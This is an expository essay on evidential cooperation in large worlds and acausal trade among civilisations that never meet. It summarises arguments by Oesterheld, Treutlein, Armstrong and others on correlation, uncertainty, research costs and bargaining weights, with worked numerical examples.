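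A civilisation might likewise help beings who do not know it exists. Oesterheld suggests that the inhabitants of a universe with very simple physical laws might see no reason to believe in other universes, and so would cooperate only among themselves. Inhabitants of more complicated universes would still have reason to help them, because refusing would be evidence that others refuse in similar circumstances. They can safely exclude agents who never cooperate on superrational grounds, since no superrational agent would lose by that rule. Excluding more agents than that is risky, because other civilisations may adopt narrow rules of their own.

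Cooperation can break down if the players know their places in the line. The first player has no predecessor and therefore no reason to give. The second, expecting nothing from the first, also keeps the money, and the same reasoning applies to every later player. The players could avoid this by committing to give before they learned their places. Updateless decision theories recommend acting on the commitment one would have made before learning one's place. Without such a commitment, a civilisation that discovered it was the most powerful would lose its reason to help the others.

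Verification matters much less under evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL). A civilisation that only pretends to help gains nothing, because nobody is watching, and its pretence is evidence that others are pretending too. Oesterheld concludes that only sincere effort brings any benefit. It therefore doesn't matter if outsiders fail to recognise small design concessions as generous.

### Trade by modelling the partner

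In acausal trade, agents who cannot interact each act on a prediction of the other, instead of relying on similarity. As Oesterheld describes it, each side has a model of the other, perhaps because it knows the other's source code, and cooperates if and only if the other does. This gives each side an incentive to cooperate, much as the threat of retaliation does in a repeated game.

The simplest way to carry out this policy is for each civilisation to predict the other by simulating it, but this never finishes. A's simulation of B must contain B's simulation of A, which must contain another simulation of B, and so on. Oesterheld points out that programs with access to each other's source code can sometimes avoid this problem by proving things about each other. For example, suppose that A and B know they both follow this rule: cooperate if you can prove statement S, where S is "if there is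 a proof that we both cooperate, then we both cooperate".

1. If there is a proof that both cooperate, there is also a proof of S, because a conditional is true whenever its second half is.
2. If there is a proof of S, both cooperate, since that is their rule.
3. It follows that if there is a proof that both cooperate, then both cooperate. This is S itself, so S now has a proof.
4. Both civilisations can find this proof, so both cooperate.

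The underlying result is Payor's lemma. The proof is short and involves no simulation, but each side must know how the other decides. Civilisations that have never met cannot inspect each other's decision rules, so they would have to infer which rules are common among civilisations.

| | ECL | Acausal trade |
|---|---|---|
| What a civilisation must know | That agents elsewhere reason much as it does | How its partner decides |
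| Why cooperating pays | Its choice is evidence that similar agents cooperate | The partner cooperates only with cooperators |
| Who returns the favour | Possibly a third party | The partner |
| Main difficulty | Correlation with agents who have different values | Modelling an unseen partner accurately |

Oesterheld says ECL may be seen as a special case of acausal trade in which similarity provides the correlation without explicit modelling. He therefore thinks humans can already use ECL, whereas most discussion of acausal trade concerns superintelligent AIs.

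### Shared norms instead of separate bargains

One-to-one trades may be a small part of what civilisations that never meet could do for each other. A civilisation that makes paperclips for a single imagined partner gains nothing if it misjudges that partner. If it instead makes something that a great many civilisations would welcome, many of them can reward it. Civilisations could also settle on norms, including norms about which trades to refuse. A norm is easier to agree on when it is already common, and more civilisations will adopt it if they expect others to do so.

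Norms about boundaries are good candidates because almost every living thing has a boundary to maintain, such as a cell membrane, a skin, a fence or a border. Independent thinkers are more likely to arrive at "do not enter my home without my consent" than at a rule about fashion. On a larger scale, the same norm would require consent before visiting an inhabited planet or filling another civilisation's surroundings with copies of oneself. Much human moral philosophy already resembles a search for rules that people would accept knowing that everyone else was reflecting on them too.

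This approach requires less knowledge than one-to-one trade, but it captures less of the gain between civilisations with orthogonal values. Norms about boundaries mainly prevent harm, and civilisations that never meet have few ways to violate each other's boundaries. No general norm would lead a staple maker to choose red. A norm of making concessions that sacrifice little to any values that are likely to be common would do more, but in practice it would be almost the same as ECL. Civilisations might instead combine all their values into one joint function, but they would still need shared rules about whom to include and how. They might also accept norms and then break them, as humans sometimes do.

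### Who can take part

Oesterheld lists five conditions that an agent must meet to gain from ECL:

1. It cares about the state of the world, and not only about its own actions or experiences.
2. It cares about what happens in the places where its potential partners live.
3. Others can work out its values in enough detail to act on them.
4. Others have the power to further those values.
5. The exchange leaves both sides better off, so it is not a zero-sum division of resources.

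The first condition excludes fewer agents than it might seem. In a survey that Oesterheld cites, only about 24% of philosophers called themselves consequentialists, who judge acts by their results, while 44% favoured an ethics of duty or virtue. But people who think killing is wrong usually also want fewer murders, which others can help bring about.

The second condition may exclude many more. Most people in rich countries would save a child drowning nearby but give little to distant strangers. As an extreme case, Oesterheld imagines the Namuhs, an intelligent species that cares only about its own kind and could not exist under our laws of physics. They might reason about cooperation exactly as we do, but we could make nothing they value.

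Others can satisfy the third condition without identifying any particular species. They only have to promote values that many superrational agents hold, and people often help each other without being able to describe their own values fully.

An agent can fail the fourth condition by being too good at getting what it wants. Oesterheld describes a civilisation of brilliant mathematicians who value each discovery only once, no matter who makes it or where. Outsiders don't know what the mathematicians have already proved, and would probably find only results the mathematicians would have found anyway.

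The paperclip queen and the staple king fail the fifth condition when steel is equally useful to both. Oesterheld adds a version in which each ruler becomes more efficient at making a product the more of it they make. Each universe should then make only one product, and if neither universe is better suited to making the other ruler's product, each ruler might as well make their own.

### Beliefs that make cooperation rational

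Game theorists usually look for a Nash equilibrium, in which each player does as well as possible, taking the others' choices as fixed. Treutlein finds that this equilibrium is trivial when each civilisation's total is the sum of what every region contributes, because every civilisation then pursues its own values at home and ignores the rest.

He therefore uses the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn's idea of a dependency equilibrium, in which the players share a belief about what they will all do. This may include the belief that their choices are connected. For each player, every action that the belief treats as possible must have the highest expected payoff, given what taking it would indicate about the others. As *Elliptic curves in game theory* (2025) explains, the players maximise *conditional* expected payoff, instead of the expected payoff that players maximise in a Nash equilibrium.

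A game for two players shows how this works. Each can give the other $2 or take $1 for themselves.

| How often the players believe their choices match | Expected payoff from cooperating | Expected payoff from defecting | Can cooperation be part of a dependency equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always | $2.00 | $1.00 | Yes, both cooperate |
| 75% of the time, whichever choice a player makes | $1.50 | $1.50 | Yes, each cooperates half the time |
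| 60% of the time, whichever choice a player makes | $1.20 | $1.80 | No |

In the second row, the two actions are equally good, so a player has no reason to avoid either. In the first row, everyone expects cooperation, so defection has probability zero and it is unclear what defecting would indicate. Spohn deals with this by giving defection a tiny probability and letting it shrink towards zero.

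In general, a player should cooperate if the benefit they would get from the other player's cooperation, multiplied by how much their own cooperation raises the probability of it, is greater than what they give up by cooperating. Oesterheld derives the same rule. In this game, cooperating must raise that probability by at least 50 percentage points.

Small design concessions require far less correlation. In the habitat example, a civilisation that makes the 0.1 change loses 0.005 and the other gains 0.1, so each should make the change if doing so makes the other at least 5 percentage points more likely to do the same. For a change of 0.01, the threshold is 0.5 points. Because the loss shrinks faster than the gain as the change gets smaller, any positive correlation justifies some concession, provided that the makers' graph is flat at the top.

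Treutlein proves that every outcome that improves on a Nash equilibrium for all players is a dependency equilibrium. Cooperation without contact is therefore at least consistent with each civilisation choosing rationally. But the result also means that the concept rules out very little. The concept does not identify which compromise civilisations should adopt or explain why they would believe that their choices are connected.

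*Totally mixed conditional independence equilibria of generic games* (2025) describes a range of equilibria, from Nash equilibria, where choices are independent, to dependency equilibria, where they may all be connected. In between, a network specifies whose choices depend on whose. These intermediate equilibria may suit civilisations better, since each civilisation's choices would probably correlate with those of some others but not all. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) studies agents that learn alongside other agents. It introduces a more general equilibrium and shows that every dependency equilibrium is a special case of it.

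### Whether evidence is a reason to act

Causal decision theory evaluates an act only by what it causes. Your answer in the donation game has no effect on the other answers, so this theory recommends taking the $5. In Newcomb's problem, you can take a closed box alone or together with a second box containing $1,000, and a reliable predictor has put $1 million in the closed box only if it expects you to take that box alone. Causal decision theory recommends taking both. In the survey that Oesterheld cites, about 30% of philosophers would take both boxes and about 20% only the closed one, and specialists in decision theory were especially likely to take both. Oesterheld finds the case against causal decision theory much stronger than the case for it, but ECL still depends on a disputed premise.

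A causal decision theorist can still accept a limited form of the argument. Suppose you learn that someone will copy you tonight and make you play the donation game against the copies tomorrow. If you can commit yourself today to cooperating, you will cause all the copies to cooperate. This commitment can't influence civilisations that already exist elsewhere. Oesterheld notes that the limited argument might still cover very many agents if the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics is right, since the universe would then be constantly splitting into branches that contain near-copies of us. But recent copies would mostly share our values, so they would have little to trade with us.

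A less technical form of the objection is that nothing anyone does here can change what happens in a distant galaxy. Supporters of ECL agree, but hold that a choice can be good because of what it indicates. That sounds like a mistake in some cases. Oesterheld discusses Yudkowsky's example of a gene that causes fatal throat abscesses and also makes people chew gum, even though gum protects against the abscesses. Someone who avoided gum because chewing it would be evidence that they had the gene would be more likely to die.

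Oesterheld replies that the two kinds of correlation have different sources. The gene produces a craving for gum, and someone who reasons carefully about the medical research learns little about their genes from the conclusion they reach. In the donation game, the reasoning itself produces the correlation. Hofstadter compared such reasoning to schoolchildren dividing 507 by 13, who work out the answer rather than choose it. Two children in different countries will both get 39 if they calculate correctly, though neither affects the other. The dispute is over whether a decision about cooperation is enough like long division for the comparison to hold. No experiment can settle it, because if two copies cooperate and both do well, a causal decision theorist will still say that either would have done better by defecting.

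One's own choice also stops being useful evidence about what others will choose once better evidence is available. Oesterheld imagines a postal worker with an excellent record of predictions, who tells you that 18 of the other 19 players will defect. Your own choice then adds almost no evidence about theirs, and you should defect unless you had already committed to cooperating. Isolation prevents civilisations from inspecting each other, but it also prevents them from receiving such predictions, so each civilisation's choice can remain evidence about the others' choices, as ECL requires.

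### Correlation with the like-minded

If a civilisation's choices are evidence only about near-copies of itself, ECL achieves nothing, because near-copies share its values and don't need to bargain. Oesterheld is sceptical of this objection, since agents with very different goals can use the same decision theory. However, strong correlation between people's decisions appears to be rare on Earth. When Hofstadter ran a version of the prisoner's dilemma with his friends and colleagues, 14 defected and 6 cooperated. One of the cooperators had flipped a coin, and another said he didn't want an international journal to record him as a defector. Oesterheld leans towards thinking that most people have no strong intuitions about such correlation in daily life.

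Correlation with like-minded civilisations counts against cooperating. If a civilisation makes concessions, it has evidence that others with its values are making them too, and each of those concessions is a loss by its own standards. Suppose there are two sets of values, with equally many civilisations holding each. A civilisation that decides to concede should think each like-minded civilisation 10 percentage points more likely to concede, but each of the others only 1 point more likely. For every hundred civilisations of each kind, it should expect ten more concessions by its own side and one more by the other.

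| Size of the change | Loss from ten concessions by its own side | Gain from one concession by the other side | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0005 | 0.01 | +0.0095 |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.1 | +0.05 |
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 0.5 | −0.75 |

The figures use the same curves as the habitat example. Weak correlation with differently minded civilisations rules out large concessions first, and only zero correlation would rule out the smallest. The gains can still be very small, especially if a civilisation is also unsure whether suitable partners exist.

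### Infinite worlds

ECL needs many agents, but it may run into problems if there are infinitely many. If an infinite universe already contains infinitely many happy lives, adding a billion more leaves the total infinite, so no action seems better than any other for someone who wants to increase the total. Oesterheld finds it unclear whether ECL worsens this problem or helps solve it, because a correlated choice is linked to an infinite amount of value even though each civilisation affects only a finite part. He expects an eventual solution to leave most conclusions from finite cases intact.

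A possible solution is to compare averages over larger and larger volumes of space. Suppose every civilisation belongs to a pair that exchanges concessions of 0.1 radian on a quarter-circle frontier. The sum over the whole universe is infinite with or without the exchange, but the average per civilisation is about 10% higher with it. An isolated act makes no difference to this average, because one civilisation is a vanishing share of an infinite number. A choice that is evidence about what a fixed fraction of all civilisations choose raises the expected average, so ECL fares better by this measure than ordinary action.

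However, the average depends on the order in which one counts the regions. Within a single space, a natural order is to count outward in expanding spheres, but separate universes have no distances between them and so no obvious order. The problem is harder under modal realism, the view that every possible world exists. Oesterheld observes that everything that can happen would then happen somewhere, whatever anyone chose to do.

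## What uncertainty about the other side costs

The gains calculated so far assume that the other civilisation exists and will do its part. Without contact, neither is certain. In *Acausal trade*, a series of online posts, the researcher Stuart Armstrong models the problem as a set of rooms, each with some probability of containing an agent. The agents never meet, each can act only in its own room, and none can be sure who else exists or what they want. An agent can still give up some of what it values to produce something that the others might value.

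### Why the gain falls twice

Suppose two civilisations have orthogonal values and quarter-circle frontiers, and each believes with probability p that the other exists and will cooperate. If each turns its design by an angle θ towards the other's favourite, it keeps cos θ from its own region and expects p sin θ from the other. The expected total is largest when tan θ = p, where it equals √(1 + p²), compared with 1 without a bargain.

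| Probability of a cooperating partner (p) | Best turn | Value kept at home | Value given to the partner, if it exists | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45° | 0.707 | 0.707 | 41% |
| 0.5 | 26.6° | 0.894 | 0.447 | 12% |
| 0.25 | 14.0° | 0.970 | 0.243 | 3.1% |
| 0.1 | 5.7° | 0.995 | 0.100 | 0.5% |
| 0.01 | 0.6° | 0.99995 | 0.010 | 0.005% |

When p is small, the gain is about p²/2, so halving the probability cuts the gain to about a quarter. If the partner is less likely to exist, a concession is less likely to be returned, and each side therefore concedes less. Treutlein credits Armstrong with identifying this effect, the "double decrease". If both sides kept to the 45-degree turn when p was 0.1, each would keep 71% of the value of its own region and expect 7% from the other, which is 22% worse than no bargain at all. They therefore turn by only 5.7 degrees, and a partner that does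 exist receives 10% of its maximum instead of 71%.

A very large number of possible partners can make up for a low probability that each one exists. With N possible partners, all with orthogonal values and each existing with probability p, the best bargain on a spherical frontier multiplies each civilisation's total by √(1 + Np²). If p is 0.1, a hundred possible partners produce a gain of 41%, the same as one certain partner. On average, about ten of the hundred will exist, but ten certain partners would have more than tripled each civilisation's total. The gain is smaller under uncertainty because each civilisation has to spread its concessions over a hundred sets of values, most of which belong to civilisations that don't exist and so can't reciprocate. If p is one in a million, it takes a trillion possible partners to reach 41%.

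### Beliefs about how common each kind is

In a very large universe, most kinds of civilisation probably exist somewhere, and the uncertainty is about how common each kind is. Treutlein points out that when there are very many civilisations, the total value a civilisation gets depends almost entirely on what the others make, rather than on what it makes in its own region. A civilisation therefore gains from a compromise if it expects to benefit more from other kinds of civilisation than it loses from concessions by its own kind. It weights the benefit and the loss by how common it believes each kind to be.

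Treutlein works out the gains for two kinds of civilisation that each believe their own kind is at least as common as the other. His probability is a share of all the other players, rather than the chance that one particular partner exists. The gain therefore peaks when the share is one half and both kinds believe they are equally common. He compares value that grows with the square root of resources, which gives the quarter-circle frontier, with value that grows with their logarithm. His formulas give these gains:

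| Share of others believed to be of the other kind | Square-root returns | Logarithmic returns, 100 units of resources | Logarithmic returns, a billion units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 41% | 70% | 93% |
| 25% | 5.4% | 17% | 30% |
| 10% | 0.6% | 3.3% | 9.4% |
| 1% | 0.005% | 0 | 0.7% |

With logarithmic returns and plenty of resources, the double decrease almost disappears. A civilisation that spends a tenth of its billion units on the other kind's values, instead of half, still gives them 92% as much value. Each side expects less from a rarer partner but has little reason to make its own gift less valuable. Treutlein connects this case with Eric Drexler's idea of a "Paretotopia", in which securing the gains from cooperation matters far more than getting a larger share of them. With only 100 units, trade stops when the other kind's share falls to 1%, because it would then receive a single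 unit, which is worth nothing in this model.

Rarity alone does not cause the double decrease. Suppose both kinds agree that one of them makes up 1% of all civilisations, and the frontiers are quarter circles. If every civilisation adopts a design 0.1 radian from the majority's favourite, the minority gets about ten times as much as before. The majority also gains slightly, from 0.99 to 0.995, because the minority's regions now also produce things the majority values. The gain shrinks to 0.005% only if each kind believes it is the 99%.

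Doubts about how others make decisions have a similar effect. Treutlein shows that if some civilisations of a given kind will not cooperate, the effect is the same as if that kind were less common. The compromise depends on how likely each kind is to cooperate relative to the others. If only one in a thousand civilisations of every kind cooperates, the same compromise is still worthwhile for those that do, because like-minded civilisations that refuse to cooperate make no concessions either. But if a civilisation thinks its own kind is ten times as likely to cooperate as an equally numerous other kind, it should concede no more than it would to a single partner with a one-in-ten chance of existing.

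### Concessions that do not shrink

Some features can be changed without any loss to the maker, such as the colour of staples when pigment costs nothing. The maker should then make every staple red even if a civilisation that loves red has only a one in ten chance of existing. If two civilisations can each satisfy the other completely in this way, the expected gain is p, or 50% when p is 0.5 and 10% when it is 0.1. This is twenty times the quarter-circle gain when p is 0.1 and two hundred times the gain when p is 0.01. A civilisation should therefore favour features it is indifferent to over compromises on features it cares about, and should do so more strongly when it is less sure of its partner.

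If the pigment uses 1% of the steel budget, colouring the staples is worthwhile only when p is above 1%. The threshold for specialisation is much higher, at 20% for the paperclip queen and the staple king, who can each make five times as much of the other's product as of their own. If p is 50%, each can expect two and a half times as much from swapping products as from not trading. Below 20% they should not trade at all, because on a straight frontier a small swap loses the same fraction of what each gives up as a large one.

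### Paying to find out what others want

So far each civilisation has known what its possible partner values. Finding out takes resources, and a civilisation must spend them whether or not the partner exists. If this uses up a fixed fraction F of what the civilisation could get from its own region, the quarter-circle bargain is worthwhile only when √(1 + p²) − 1 is greater than F. When F is small, p must be above roughly √(2F). The table shows how likely cooperation must be for each kind of gain to make up for the resources spent.

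| Kind of gain | Cost of 0.1% | Cost of 1% | Cost of 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concessions on a quarter-circle frontier | 4.5% | 14% | 46% |
| A free feature that satisfies the partner completely | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |
| Fivefold specialisation | 20% | 20% | 22% |
| A shared good with a million contributors, worth a thousandth of the private good to each | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.11% |

The need for research weakens the case for quarter-circle concessions the most. If the research takes more than 41%, these concessions are not worthwhile even with a partner who is certain to cooperate. Research hardly affects the other two large gains, from specialisation and from shared goods, because cooperation there either returns enough to cover the research or isn't worthwhile anyway.

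Research on a set of values takes a fixed amount of resources, which matters less to a rich civilisation. If a civilisation controls a hundred billion galaxies and uses one of them for research, concessions on a quarter-circle frontier are worthwhile even when the chance of a partner is only about one in 220,000. But each additional set of values needs its own research, and on a spherical frontier it adds at most about p²/2 to the gain. A civilisation should therefore study the most common values first and stop well before it has covered them all.

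### What simulations and evolution could reveal

This kind of research cannot identify a particular distant civilisation. In *Acausal trade*, Armstrong stresses that agents elsewhere have only statistical knowledge of the universe's initial conditions and of how often life evolves, perhaps supplemented by simulations.

The online essay *If we're in a sim, it's being used for acausal trade* argues that a trader would want to simulate a world like ours, whose civilisation is about to become able to make lasting deals. The simulation would provide information about who holds power after artificial general intelligence is developed, what they value, and whether they want to trade. Someone who ran it for entertainment could sell this information to traders.

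Simulations are least useful for learning about rare values. If a fraction p of civilisations hold certain values, it takes about 1/p runs on average to produce one example. The gain from serving those values is about p²/2, so searching for them is worthwhile only if each run uses less than about p³/2 of a region. This limit is one part in 2,000 when p is 0.1 and one part in two million when p is 0.01. The same runs would reveal more common values along the way, so a civilisation might sensibly start a search even if it would not be worth continuing until the rare values appeared.

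Reasoning about evolution takes less work. Oesterheld suggests starting with human values and asking whether biological and cultural evolution would favour each one elsewhere, or whether it is an accident of human history. He warns that this can easily turn into inventing stories about why human customs must be universal. The method also needs a way to discover values that no human has ever held.

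Only the values of civilisations that would cooperate matter, and these may not be typical. Oesterheld looks for clues in surveys of people who take one box in Newcomb's problem. Among philosophers, this choice correlates only very weakly with other views (about 0.15 at most). On LessWrong, an online forum whose members strongly favour taking one box, most people are politically liberal and unusually concerned about animals. Oesterheld considers this very weak evidence about other civilisations, because early adopters of an idea often differ from later ones, as the computer users of 1970 differed from those of today. He also suggests that cooperation is more relevant to people whose values are far from their own society's mainstream. If he is right, the most willing partners may be the ones whose values are hardest to guess.

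### When two partners want different colours

Suppose a maker believes there is a 6% chance that someone wants red staples and a 5% chance that someone wants blue ones. If the partners' values are linear, making all the staples red gives the largest expected benefit. Dividing the staples between the colours is better if each partner mainly wants some staples of its colour to exist, because the first few are then worth more than the rest.

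Not knowing which colour a partner wants reduces the gains from trade, even though the maker loses nothing by changing the colour. Suppose two civilisations each have a 50% chance of existing from the other's point of view, and each could want any of ten colours. If both guess, each has a 5% chance that its partner exists and picks the right colour, so the expected gain falls from 50% to 5%. The gain on a spherical frontier also falls about tenfold, from 12% to 1.2%, because each civilisation has to divide its concessions among ten possibilities. The ignorance does not reduce the gains if the ten possible wishes concern ten different features that the maker can change without loss, since it can then grant them all.

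When one civilisation wants more of something and another wants less of it, a civilisation that could make it for them should count only the difference between the two preferences. Oesterheld proposes that when cooperators are about equally divided on an issue, none of them should act on it. He quotes Toby Ord's suggestion that charities on opposite sides of the gun control and abortion debates could stop spending some of their money against each other and give it to a cause they agree on. Oesterheld also notes that Marxism, Islam and the United States each have many supporters and many opponents, so a distant civilisation cannot assume that promoting any of them would help on balance.

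This is one reason he recommends concentrating on wishes that many kinds of civilisation are likely to share. But a civilisation may care about shared concerns only after its own peculiar ones are satisfied, or it may have no shared concerns at all. Either kind would lose from a compromise that moved resources towards shared concerns.

### Rules for acting on little knowledge

Simple rules can replace most of this calculation. Lukas Gloor proposes several in *Commenting on MSR, Part 2*, an informal and openly speculative essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that works on reducing suffering. The simplest is to help the values of other cooperators a great deal when this requires little sacrifice, and to avoid harming them for a small gain. Gloor thinks this rule is unlikely to go wrong, but he considers it vague and expects its gains to fall far short of the maximum.

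Calculations for a quarter-circle frontier support him on both points. A civilisation that always turned its designs by 0.1 radian towards its best guess would lose at most 0.5%, and if others did the same, it would gain overall whenever p was above 5%. At p = 0.5 it would gain 4.5% without needing to know p, compared with a possible 12%.

Gloor also advises against trying to serve as many sets of values as possible, because each new participant offers only a share of its attention, and that share shrinks as more join. He would start with values that people on Earth already hold, since people know these best and can talk to those who hold them. Doing so is evidence that civilisations elsewhere also serve the values they know, an arrangement he considers reasonable and efficient. It puts civilisations with orthogonal values at a disadvantage, because the partners with the most to offer are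 often the least familiar. If everyone helps only familiar values, a civilisation whose values nobody else has encountered will receive nothing.

Gloor's partial remedy is a lottery in which each participant uses a random draw to decide whether to study an unfamiliar set of values, with a probability that reflects how common those values are. Suppose there are a thousand civilisations, each with different values and a quarter-circle frontier. Each studies one of these sets of values at random and turns its design halfway towards those values. On average, every civilisation then receives help from one other, so each expects a gain of 41% while carrying out only one research project. Participants must commit to acting on the draw, because the scheme fails if they would ignore an unlikely result.

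Self-deception may be the greatest danger in using such rules. In the CLR essay, Gloor uses "superrationalizing" for cases where people think they are following one rule but another guides their behaviour. A civilisation with popular values might decide that it is enough to serve whatever is most popular, while one with rare values might insist that everyone take special care of rare ones. Each believes its rule is impartial, but it chose the rule for reasons the other does not share, so it has no evidence that the other will follow the same rule. Gloor tentatively thinks such mistakes are less likely when people work on something they also value themselves, but that kind of cooperation offers the least to civilisations that share no values with their partners.

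### Unusual civilisations and separate networks

Civilisations with unusual values have little to gain from trade, because nobody elsewhere knows they exist. Armstrong observes in *Acausal trade* that a civilisation may treat its own existence as evidence that its kind is fairly common. Civilisations of other kinds lack this evidence and will still consider it rare. Each kind therefore gives its own values more weight than outsiders do, and this pattern of beliefs produces the double decrease.

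Unusual agents also have less reason to give. Armstrong imagines a large population of humans who all share the same values and will give one member complete power. The choice happens to fall on someone whose decisions have no connection with how the rest decide. No distant agent could have predicted this, so the new ruler can stop cooperating without affecting how anyone elsewhere treats humanity. The population cannot plan this, because the appointment would then no longer be an unlikely accident.

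Armstrong concludes that if every agent is unusual enough, there may be no acausal trade. To estimate how unusual they would have to be, suppose there are M civilisations elsewhere, and each has one of K orthogonal sets of values, all equally likely. If the frontier is spherical and every civilisation spreads its concessions over all K, each gets √(1 + M²/K) times what it would get without trade. A million civilisations could therefore have a trillion possible sets of values and still gain 41%. With a thousand trillion, they would gain only 0.05%. Even to gain 41%, each civilisation would have to study a trillion sets of values, and each study would have to use less than about half a trillionth of a region's resources to be worthwhile. Unless research takes extraordinarily few resources, Armstrong's pessimism is justified for values that have nothing in common. It is less justified if civilisations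 that are unusual as a whole still share some ordinary concerns, such as care for others, which outsiders could guess and serve.

Cooperators might also divide into separate networks, for example because they disagree about what counts as a fair exchange or predict each other in different ways. On a spherical frontier, a hundred civilisations in one network can each reach ten times their original total. If they divide into ten networks of ten, each civilisation reaches only 3.2 times its original total. Civilisations that doubt their network will last will also concede less to its other members. The larger gains favour a single large network, while the effort of learning about every member's values favours small ones.

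### Deals with agents who may not exist

The double decrease would disappear if agents acted as though they had made a deal before any of them knew who would exist. Suppose each of two possible civilisations has a probability p of existing, and each set of values can be satisfied whether or not anyone holds it. Without a deal, each set of values gets p on average. With a deal in which any civilisation that exists turns its design by 45 degrees, each set gets 1.41p on average. The gain is 41% however small p is, because each civilisation makes the full concession even if its partner never exists.

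Armstrong deliberately leaves such deals out of his model in *Acausal trade*. He assumes that an agent owes nothing to values it might have had, and acknowledges that without this assumption acausal trade could reduce to everyone maximising a single combined set of values. A civilisation that already exists has good reason to refuse such a deal. If p is 0.1, honouring the deal leaves it with only 78% of what it could have had by ignoring the deal, and it never had a chance to accept or reject the terms. The possible agents would also need to agree on how likely each of them was to exist, and have some way to exclude those that could not exist.

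## Agreeing on terms, and the danger of threats

Two civilisations that are willing to cooperate still have to settle how much each will do for the other. If each controls one region with a quarter-circle frontier, no further gains are possible once both regions have the same design. Both gain from the bargain if that design lies between 30 and 60 degrees from the first civilisation's favourite. At 30 degrees the first civilisation gets 1.73 and the second gets 1, the same as it had before. At 60 degrees these payoffs are reversed. The midpoint is an obvious choice for equal civilisations, but there may be no obvious choice for civilisations that differ in size, abilities and values.

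Oesterheld illustrates the difficulty with three people who can send each other cake but cannot talk. The first likes vanilla twice as much as strawberry and has one cake of each flavour. The second likes strawberry four times as much as vanilla and has three vanilla cakes. The third likes both equally and has one strawberry cake. Suppose each person values a cake of the flavour they like less at 1. Two of the many possible plans then compare as follows.

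| | Vanilla lover | Strawberry lover | Person who likes both |
|---|---|---|---|
| No exchange | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Plan A: three vanilla; one strawberry; one of each | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Plan B: two vanilla; two strawberry; two vanilla | 4 | 8 | 2 |

Everyone prefers either plan to no exchange, but the vanilla lover does best under A and the strawberry lover under B. Everyone also needs to follow the same plan. If the strawberry lover follows A while the person who likes both follows B, that person gives away a strawberry cake, receives one vanilla cake and gains nothing.

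A mismatch does less damage on a smooth frontier. If two equal civilisations each expect the bargain that favours them most, each turns its design by only 30 degrees and gets 1.37 instead of 1.41. The damage is much greater when a benefit depends on how many others act. In another of Oesterheld's examples, adapted from Hofstadter, 20 people can each reply to a letter, and if exactly five reply, those five win a billion dollars each. Without a way to choose the five, they do best if each replies with a probability of one in four, which succeeds only about 20% of the time.

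### One set of weights for everyone

The economist John Harsanyi showed that a compromise must maximise a weighted sum of everyone's utilities if it meets a modest condition: whenever everyone likes one prospect at least as much as another, the compromise ranks it at least as high.

Efficiency requires different civilisations to use the same weights, though Harsanyi's theorem does not. Suppose two equal civilisations each count their own values twice as heavily as the other's. On a quarter-circle frontier, each turns its design by 26.6 degrees and gets 1.34. If both then turned slightly further, each would gain twice as much from the other's region as it lost at home. Oesterheld suspected that any such bias wastes gains, and Treutlein later proved this for smooth frontiers.

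The parties must still choose weights, and utilities have no natural unit that would settle the choice. Multiplying all of one person's utilities by 100 describes the same preferences but gives that person a hundred times the influence on an unweighted sum. One remedy is to rescale everyone's utilities so that the worst outcome counts as 0 and the best as 1. Oesterheld rejects this because it can leave some parties worse off than they would be with no deal. A millionaire who gave equal weight to a beggar's preferences would devote half of her resources to them and receive little in return. Oesterheld would prefer weights that give everyone equal expected gains. He mentions variance normalisation as a promising approach, which rescales utilities so that each party's utilities have the same variance across the possible outcomes.

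Treutlein objects that variance normalisation can also leave a party worse off. In his example, one party can save the other a loss of 3 by accepting a loss of 1, and the other can do nothing useful in return. Their utilities have equal variance, so the sacrifice raises the normalised sum. The example is somewhat unfair, since no bargain could have benefited the party that makes the sacrifice. But the objection also holds where both sides could gain, as in Treutlein's case of a three-quarters majority and a one-quarter minority with quarter-circle frontiers. If the possible designs are spread evenly along the frontier, variance normalisation weights the two sets of values equally, and every region gets the halfway design. Each set of values then reaches 0.71, but the majority had 0.75 without a deal.

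The right weights also depend on what the parties know when they choose them. Oesterheld imagines two people, one who likes vanilla cake twice as much as strawberry and one with the opposite preference. Both will use a machine that makes only one flavour, and each can send one cake to themselves or 1.2 cakes to the other person. If they think both flavours are equally likely, they do best to agree that whoever likes the flavour more will get all the cake. Each then expects 2.2 units of value, compared with 1.5 if they keep their own cake. Once they learn that the machine makes vanilla, the strawberry lover gets nothing from this agreement and would prefer weights under which they swap. Oesterheld recommends committing to the first agreement early. Civilisations that had learned different things before they chose would still tend to settle on different weights.

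### The Nash bargaining solution

Treutlein prefers to choose the outcome directly and work out the weights from it. He suggests the Nash bargaining solution, which is the outcome that maximises the product of the parties' gains. Each party's gain is what it gets from the bargain minus what it gets at the disagreement point. Nobody can end up worse off than without a deal, and rescaling a party's utility doesn't change the result.

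Tomasik applies the rule to his example of deep ecologists and animal welfarists. Suppose the ecologists have an 80% chance of winning full control and the welfarists have 20%, so without a deal they expect 80 and 20 points. On his frontier, the ecologists get D = 100 − A²/100 points when the welfarists get A.

| Welfarists (A) | Ecologists (D) | Welfarists' gain | Ecologists' gain | Product of gains |
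|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 96 | 0 | 16 | 0 |
| 28 | 92.2 | 8 | 12.2 | 97 |
| 33.3 | 88.9 | 13.3 | 8.9 | 119 |
| 40 | 84 | 20 | 4 | 80 |
| 44.7 | 80 | 24.7 | 0 | 0 |

Setting the derivative of (A − 20)(20 − A²/100) to zero gives 3A² − 40A − 2000 = 0, so the best point is A = 33.3 and D = 88.9. At that point the ecologists lose two thirds of a point for each extra point the welfarists get. The same outcome therefore maximises a weighted sum in which a point for the ecologists counts one and a half times as much as one for the welfarists, although the ecologists are four times as likely to win.

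Treutlein hopes that civilisations elsewhere would find the same rule, because a few simple conditions single it out. The outcome must be efficient, and it must not depend on the scale of anyone's utility or on which party is which. If some parties kept their shares and the others renegotiated, the others must end up with the same shares as before. The rule also emerges from a model in which two parties take turns making offers, as the risk that talks break down in any round shrinks towards zero. Treutlein acknowledges that his hope rests on a judgement about psychology rather than a proof. Tomasik adds that economists have proposed several rules for more than two parties, and that these may divide the gains differently.

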